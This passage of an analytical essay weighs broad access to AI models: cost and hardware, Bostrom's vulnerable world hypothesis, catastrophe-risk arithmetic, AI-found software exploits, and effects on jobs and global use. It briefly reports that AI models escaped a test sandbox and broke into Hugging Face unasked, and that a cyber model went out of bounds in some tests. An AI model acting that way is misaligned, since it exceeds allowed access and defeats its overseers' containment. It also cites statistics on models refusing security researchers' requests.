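Two models with the same test score may not be equally useful. If a test's questions are public, a model's training data may include them or very similar ones. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt its main index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the new version and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The new test accounts for only part of that gap, since Claude Fable 5.2 is also a newer model.

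Long jobs also magnify small differences in reliability. Two models that get each step right 98% and 95% of the time look almost equal on short questions. On a 32-step job where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second only 19%. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated attacks than on short tasks. Open-weight models were also well behind in the tests with unfamiliar laws of physics.

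Still, many people don't need a model that matches the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open-weight model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, but they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Once an open model is good enough to write a shop's booking software, the shopkeeper can use it for that however much better frontier models become.

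### Three prices

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A customer cares more about the price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. AISI's figures show the difference:

| Open model and the closed model it was compared with | 100 million tokens | One task both always solved |
|---|---|---|
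| GLM-5.2 / Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro / Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

DeepSeek's model was about 71 times cheaper per token but about 45 times cheaper per finished task, probably because it used more tokens for each task. GLM-5.2's saving was bigger per task than per token.

These are tasks that both models always solved. If a model succeeds with probability s and each attempt costs c, the average cost of one success is c/s. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model succeeded in seven of ten. Kimi K3 is therefore cheaper per success only if each attempt costs less than a seventh as much. This assumes the user can recognise a failure, which the novices in the biology studies often couldn't.

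Closed models can be cheap as well. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly higher, cost $1.04. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $0.21, less than GLM-5.2 at $0.32. GLM-5.2 had set the low price a week earlier, and three closed models then matched or beat it. For someone who only wants cheap help, competition between companies may matter as much as open weights.

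Running a large model at home is far more expensive. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the weights fill 550 gigabytes of memory, and running the model takes more. A good gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin R200, a data-centre chip, has 288, so the weights alone would almost fill two of them.

A model that fits on a home computer is much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and needs about 14 gigabytes at the same half byte per parameter. According to Tom's Hardware, it scores 20 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a household has to wait several months longer than a company that can rent a rack of chips. The household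 could also rent chips, but only if it found a willing supplier.

### Robots don't download

Premise 2 also requires machines, which spread much more slowly than software. A person with a fast home connection (one gigabit per second) could download Ergo's 550 gigabytes in about 75 minutes, and the next person could do the same without anyone building anything. But someone has to manufacture, install and maintain every robot arm, microscope and fume hood.

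China appears to be further behind in chips than in AI models. Its developers are about three months behind in models by Raschka's measure. But Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's R200 does 50 quadrillion. Huawei's customers can make up for some of this by using more chips, so the 25-fold gap exaggerates China's disadvantage. Still, catching up in chips requires factories, whereas a Chinese developer can study a rival's model by asking it questions.

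Machines get cheaper more slowly than methods improve. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, better chips alone would take about 13 years to cut costs a hundredfold, and better methods alone would take about 5. There is little reason to expect laboratory equipment to get cheaper as fast as chips did, because equipment such as a centrifuge doesn't benefit from smaller transistors the way chips do.

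The number of machines matters as well as their price. Suppose one household in a thousand had access to a capable laboratory robot, and the number of robots grew by a fifth every year, which would be fast for heavy equipment. One household in ten would have access after about 25 years. AI may shorten this by making robots easier to design and more worth buying, but factories would still have to expand.

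The knowledge of how to use machines may spread much sooner. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. A person with a screwdriver can use that help immediately. For a job that needs more equipment, such as making a battery, a person may know what to do long before they have the equipment.

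Sharing a remotely operated laboratory like Ginkgo's could shorten the wait, because people wouldn't need to own robots. But the laboratory would have a limited number of machines and could turn customers away. Someone who had downloaded a model to escape a company's control would still have to ask another company to run the experiment.

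## Does wider access make catastrophe more likely?

Most people would never use AI to cause a disaster. But if enough people could do so without anyone's permission, at least one of them would probably want to, even if that desire is extremely rare.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than careful policy.

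Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If the easy method had worked, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could have closed physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have collected all the glass and metal. Sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

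Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

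A technology can meet this definition even if it is hard to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that kills billions in the same time, one successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI could therefore create a vulnerability by bringing an extremely destructive project within reach of a small team, even if the project remained difficult.

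Bostrom doubts that anyone could stop technological progress in general or change enough people's motives. That leaves him with two general remedies, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. In his most extreme version of policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be necessary too, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter someone making a deadly germ.

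### Objections to the hypothesis

The remedy could itself cause a disaster. Bostrom admits that total surveillance would help despots, and that a world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not judge overall whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it is meant to stop, which would enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

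False alarms are a further problem. Bostrom imagines that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of 8 billion people has about 8,000 plotters, and the public would accept about 800,000 innocent prisoners. A system for detecting plotters could then wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000. A system that wrongly accused one in a hundred would jail 80 million.

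The hypothesis is also nearly impossible to refute, because it includes no specific technology or date. However many beneficial technologies people invent, the next could devastate civilization. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. That uncertainty is a good reason to look for dangerous technologies, but it does little to justify making everyone wear a camera before one is found. Narrower measures may be enough for some dangers. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that other people wouldn't need their own DNA synthesis machines.

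Bostrom's urn analogy is misleading in one respect, because how dangerous a discovery is can depend on what people have already discovered. A germ that would devastate a world without vaccines might do much less harm if people could make them in a week. Bostrom accepts this, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But he doesn't expect this to be enough where attacking remains much easier than defending.

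### One in a million

The effect of numbers can be calculated. Let N people each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one of them doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The average wait for a catastrophe is about 1/(Np) years. With p at one in a million:

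| People with the capability | Risk per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 year |
| 100 million | Practically certain | Under 4 days |

Limiting the AI to a few holders isn't enough to make the world safe, because those few can be dangerous themselves. If two governments each had a 1% yearly chance of starting a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 2% a year, the same as from 20,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance.

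John Sotos used a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to estimate how long civilisations last. One parameter describes how widely a civilisation's biotechnology spreads the power to destroy it, and the other how likely people with that power are to use it. The civilisation's expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by the product of the two. Sotos estimated a lifetime of decades to centuries for humanity.

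To show how many people might soon have the skills, Sotos counted people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques. The Daily Grail quotes his figures of more than 1.5 million over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms. If all 180,000 could cause a catastrophe and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the risk would be about 16% a year, and the chance of avoiding one for twenty years would be below 3%. No biologist has caused such a catastrophe. Probably most of the 180,000 couldn't, or the chance that a trained biologist would try is well below one in a million per year, or both.

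### Which number AI changes

The number p combines the chances that a person wants to cause a catastrophe, succeeds in preparing it, and isn't caught first. Nobody has measured these chances, so the following figures are illustrative. If one in a million of the 100 million people with the capability has the intent, that leaves 100 people. If 1% of those would succeed, that leaves one, and if one plot in ten escapes detection, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

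| Change to the illustrative figures | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Success rises from 1% to 10% | 63% |
| Escape from detection falls from 10% to 1% | 1% |
| Both of these changes | 9.5% |
| Holders fall from 100 million to 10 million | 1% |

Broad access puts the AI in more people's hands, and its help makes those who attempt a catastrophe more likely to succeed. AI could make plots easier or harder to detect, since it can help the police search for them and help plotters hide them.

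AI's effects on intent are less obvious. Past attacks are a poor guide to how many people would want a catastrophe if they could cause one. Torres (2016) argues that some people would be dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available, and gives the example of negative utilitarians, who think the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. A negative utilitarian could conclude that nobody would suffer if nobody existed, but could not act on that conclusion without such technology.

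Several of the assumptions make the risk look more certain than it is. The near certainty calculated for 100 million holders assumes that p is known. If there is an even chance that AI can't get anyone past the hardest step, the risk is at most about 50% however many people have the AI. The attempts wouldn't be independent either. A hundred plotters who used the same model might all get the same wrong advice and fail, or all succeed once the model improved. A first attack could inspire others, but it could also make governments act.

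Expert opinion helps only a little in choosing the numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with practical measures. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. But the study counted $100 billion of financial loss as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be at most 15%. The risks overlap, so the chance of avoiding them all would be higher, but the calculation is a reason not to read each estimate too literally. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief,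 not measured frequencies.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and the money to carry out biological attacks. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

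The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. That sarin was impure and the cult released it crudely, so a more skilled group with the same intent could have killed far more people.

Of the illustrative figures, a capable AI would be most likely to raise the chance of success, which was low for Aum. An AI might have caught some of the cult's scientific mistakes. But the cult already had educated people and scientific literature, so it lacked more than information. Some of the missing skill was probably tacit knowledge, and in the Boston laboratory trial, AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Nobody has tested whether today's models would do more for a well-funded group with some training,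 which is more worrying than a lone beginner.

Aum's case is also a reason for caution about the 10% chance of escaping detection. The cult worked on these weapons for years, and the Japanese police were still only about to raid its premises when it attacked the subway. Bostrom thinks that Aum and al-Qaeda, which also sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them if they had obtained them.

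### What defenders gain

OpenAI's founders hoped that many people with AI would restrain the few who misused it. Whether this would work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard attacking is compared with preventing an attack or limiting its damage. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more, the extra resources may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

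Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability s. The attacker is left with an average of 100 × s × (1 − s) usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds, and 100 × s × (1 − s/2) if the defender fixes only half.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
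|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better AI helps the attacker at first and the defender later, while in the last column it helps the attacker throughout. The hope that good AIs will contain bad ones therefore depends as much on repair as on discovery.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a similar point about publishing research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing a result does little extra harm if attackers would have found it anyway, and does a lot of good if defenders can act on it. Security researchers have long published software flaws because developers can usually fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming this practice suits other fields.

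Other defenders of open models ask how much risk the models add to that from existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this marginal risk. They found that most studies of misuse had not shown how much open models added to what people could already do with closed models or the internet. In the illustration above, if the plotters' chance of success without AI were 0.9%, the yearly risk would be 8.6% without AI and 9.5% with it, so AI would add only 0.9 percentage points.

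Estimates of marginal risk can still be misleading if each new model is compared only with the last. If every release raised the plotters' chance of success by a tenth, no single release would seem alarming, but after 25 releases the chance would be nearly eleven times as high. A comparison with the tools of several years earlier would show the increase.

### GPT-6 Cyber

Software now provides a real test of these replies. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla had already used several generations of AI to make Firefox safer. It has fixed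 many of the flaws, some with patches the model proposed.

The work on Linux was larger. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs on Android phones, cloud computers and most supercomputers. In mid-October, OpenAI's agents searched the 7% of the code that seemed most exposed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). They wrote exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into an attack, and a patch for each underlying flaw. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express.

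| Result of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit | 948 |
| Of these, previously unknown | 588 |
| Patched in the main version of Linux after ten days | 61 |
| Patches in preparation | 43 |
| Under public discussion | 299 |

Each of the 948 exploits lets someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the computer. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that they don't by themselves let anyone in from the internet. An attacker would first have to get an account, for example by stealing a password.

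The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. In July, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits of this kind for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the search. That is about $3,100 each, so the cost per exploit fell by more than half in three months. An individual couldn't afford the whole search, but a criminal group needs only one good exploit.

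Repair was much slower than discovery. After ten days, 6% of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main version of Linux, and at least 545 had no patch and weren't being publicly discussed. According to Infobae, Linux's developers made those early fixes independently during the search, and the model's patches were only proposals. The Linux figures don't support the claim, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, that the owners had patched everything.

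Ten days is a short time, and OpenAI was sending its reports in stages, starting with the most serious. By the release it had sent the developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. In June, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that many volunteers who maintain free software had more reports to sort through but no more time, and it announced help for them. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when the company described them.

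Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, and that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. But Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed flaws across all software in August, up from 5,045 in January, and ITPro reports that the number attackers exploited followed a similar trend. This evidence suggests that AI has so far helped both defenders and attackers, but it doesn't show which have gained more.

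A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits once flaws are public, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind on security tasks, defenders with early access have roughly half a year to find flaws, fix them and update devices before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws. That may be enough time for a browser that updates itself, but not for a cheap phone whose maker no longer sends updates.

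Both results come from the company that sells the model, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. The Firefox result is better supported than the other because Mozilla confirmed it.

Some of the danger doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. International Business Times reports that in a later test with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With safety instructions, it never did. At 0.07%, a million such runs would still produce about 700 violations. Ordinary work should be less tempting than the test, but opening access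 to a million careless users, rather than a thousand careful ones, could cause accidents that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### The defenders' complaint

Many defenders have only restricted access to the strongest tools. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of one set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to vetted customers, completed 95%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports complaints about refusals across the leading AI companies.

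OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers, and only the higher one, Daybreak Red, includes GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers think the lower tier's limits still leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The complaint about restricted access has merit, because a weaker model that doesn't refuse can be more useful. But giving everyone the unrestricted GPT-6 Cyber would also give it to attackers before most of the Linux flaws had patches. The complaint is strongest for maintainers of important software who can't get into the higher tier, because they have to make the repairs.

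Some defenders would struggle to use the results even if they had access. A power company can't always stop its equipment to install a patch, so it may remain exposed long after someone has written one. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested OpenAI's more permissive models on a mock power plant. With almost no guidance, a model found two unknown flaws in software that manages safety equipment settings. Dragos's AI chief, Rob T. Lee, says the research that precedes an attack is requiring less skill, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

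### Why biology is harder to repair

Biology differs most from software in how long repair takes. Once a developer has fixed a browser, copying the fix to a billion computers costs almost nothing. If a biologist finds a weakness in the human immune system, someone has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it, and get it to everyone who needs it.

Faster design helps with only the first of these steps. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December, and most of the world waited longer. If infections double every five days, a thirty-day delay multiplies them by 64. AI could shorten trials by choosing better candidates, but the slow steps Amodei described would remain.

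Biological weapons also lead Barnett and Scher to doubt "defensive acceleration", a proposal by the software developer Vitalik Buterin to invest heavily in protective technology so that it stays ahead of attackers. They are probably right about defences that have to match a particular germ. But cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne germs, and people can install air-cleaning equipment and store masks before anyone knows what the next germ will be.

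Biology is also harder for the attacker. Someone can test a software exploit thousands of times in an afternoon, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas a biological experiment takes materials, equipment and days of waiting. Many attempts would fail, and buying the materials could alert a supplier, so the chance of success is low for now. Remotely operated laboratories could raise it by supplying the equipment and practical skill, so their checks on customers may become as important as the safeguards on the AI.

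## Who would gain from broad access, and who would be left out?

The shortages that hold back an attacker also hold back everyone else. Someone whose AI can design a better kettle still needs metal, electricity, a factory, a safety certificate and customers who trust the brand. When design becomes cheap, whoever owns what stays scarce may be able to collect the money that designers used to earn, though how much depends on competition.

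### The £50 kettle

Suppose a kettle sells for £50, of which £20 goes to a design fee, £20 to materials, energy and labour, and £10 to the factory's owner. AI then cuts the design fee to almost nothing.

If many factories make kettles and all of them have the AI, one will soon charge £45 to win customers, another will charge £40, and the price will keep falling until it is about £30. Buyers get the whole saving, and the owners still earn £10 a kettle.

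A single manufacturer has no rival to undercut it. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable price is halfway between its cost per kettle and the price at which nobody would buy one. It charged £50 when its cost was £40, so the price at which nobody would buy must be £60. Once the cost falls to £20, its most profitable price is £40. It then sells twice as many kettles at twice the profit on each, so its total profit quadruples.

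| Who gets the money from one kettle | Before | After, many factories | After, one factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | £20 | About £0 | About £0 |
| Suppliers of materials, energy and labour | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| Factory owner | £10 | £10 | £20 |
| Price | £50 | £30 | £40 |

The buyer does even worse if the design was a one-off expense rather than a fee on each kettle. Saving a one-off expense doesn't change the most profitable price, so the single manufacturer would still charge £50 and keep the full £20.

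Competition between factories doesn't help buyers much if the factories all depend on one supplier. If only one mill can make the metal strip in the thermostat, it can charge more for the strip and take most of the saving. A patent, a famous brand or a unique set of data can put its owner in the same position. People who own nothing scarce gain only as buyers, though they could still gain a lot if most products became cheaper and they kept their wages.

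### Who gets better at their work

Most people's main asset is their skill, so it matters whether AI helps the less skilled catch up. Several well-known experiments found that it does. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful agents. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study of online sales agents by Liao and others in which the inexperienced gained nearly six times as much as the experienced.

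Other experiments found the opposite. Otis and others gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. Stronger businesses' results improved by 15 to 20%, depending on the draft of the paper, while weaker ones' got worse by about 8 to 10%, so on average the adviser made no difference. Bastani and others tested AI with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practising mathematics. Those with unrestricted GPT-4 did much better while practising, but when they lost the AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

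Dell'Acqua and others tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On work the model did well, consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and the rest by 17%. In the same experiment, on a problem chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

*Verified, not generated* offers a sensible explanation. AI narrowed the gap where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. It widened the gap or did harm where users had to decide what to accept. The support agents' company had already chosen whose methods the assistant would pass on. The Kenyan entrepreneurs got a long list of ideas and had to pick the good ones, which is part of being good at business.

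Skill at using AI may also differ from the skills schools measure. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group did better on average, but neither grades nor previous knowledge predicted who gained. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them. Those who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made their results less unequal.

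Someone using a general-purpose AI at home is more like the Kenyan entrepreneurs than the support agents, because nobody has checked the advice for them. This suggests that broad access would widen differences at first. But as models improve, users should be able to rely on their answers for more tasks. In the computer-based biology tests, novices who deferred to the AI already tended to do better than those who second-guessed it.

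### Fewer first jobs

Even where AI helps beginners most, an employer may respond by hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in the records of ADP, an American payroll company, using a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

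Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so this isn't mass unemployment. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than from more young people leaving or losing them.

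Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, say plainly that they can't tell how much of this AI caused. Their own tests show why. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations:

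| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last two gaps are not statistically significant by the usual standard. AI is best at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so adjusting for education might remove a false explanation or part of AI's real effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include few very small firms.

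The main competing explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. Beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job, and a manager at home finds it harder to teach and supervise them. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with, so a study that measures only one factor could easily attribute the other's effect to it. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Separately, each factor predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

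The timing gives them some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

But remote work doesn't explain everything. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, 15 of the 18 points remained. The declines were also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, a difference that remote work doesn't obviously explain. The two teams also measured different things. One counted young people in work, and the other measured the junior share of new hires, with data that ended in 2025. Remote work probably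 started the decline, and AI probably accounts for some of the widening since, but neither team has shown how much.

Whatever the cause, a young person who misses a first job loses both the wage and a chance to pick up tacit knowledge, the kind AI has the most trouble supplying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If beginners can't get these jobs, experienced workers become scarcer and more valuable.

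### Having AI and getting results from it

Most of the world doesn't use AI yet. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranked 21st in the previous quarter, with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

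Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts first-quarter use at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, a gap of 12.1 points, which has since grown to 12.6. But use grew by 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, so the South is catching up very slowly in relative terms. The figures are rough, because Microsoft starts from data about its own products and adjusts for the devices and internet access in each country. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the figures, notes that the measure leaves out some newer AI services and that including them should raise China's share in particular.

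Language is one barrier that better AI can remove by itself. Use rose quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026) attributes this partly to models getting better at Asian languages. A lack of electricity or internet connections is harder to fix, because somebody has to build them. AI use also differs between firms. Among those with at least ten employees, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found in 2024 that 41% of large companies used AI, compared with 11% of small ones. Both shares have probably risen since, but a small firm such as a bakery with twelve staff usually can't pay someone to fit AI into its work, as a large company can.

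These numbers measure use, which is a low bar. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Microsoft's threshold is 90 minutes a month, or about three minutes a day. A farmer who photographs a diseased maize leaf may get the right diagnosis within that time but be unable to afford the treatment or reach a shop that sells it. Microsoft would still count the farmer as a user, even though the harvest would not improve. However, people in the South use AI more for learning and new skills, while people in the North use it more for looking things up and getting recommendations. If that learning lasts, the count may understate what some poorer users gain.

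Price leaves out more people as tasks get larger. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. An average task on GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 in July 2026, about half of that daily amount. One of OpenAI's new mathematical results took an estimated $100 to $1,000 of computing, while $2.15 a day comes to $785 a year. These comparisons understate the problem because the $2.15 is adjusted for low local prices, so people living on that amount have fewer actual dollars to pay an American AI company. Free versions help with small questions, but nobody offers poor people $1,000 of free computing.

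People can't always buy access to the strongest model either. OpenAI ran its mathematics model on about 4,000 problems before outsiders could use it. If the problems had been in drug design, the company could have applied for patents before anyone else had started. Insiders keep this advantage even if every model eventually reaches the public, because by then they have the next one. When only the result counts, as with a cure, the public loses a few months. But people competing for the same contract or patent could lose every time if they are always a few months behind.

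### When the powerful no longer need people

A more serious fear is that the owners of the strongest AI will stop needing other people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting, striking or rebelling. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to build schools, but that reason disappears if AI does the work. If AI also runs the police, the army and the civil service, refusing to cooperate no longer gives people much power either.

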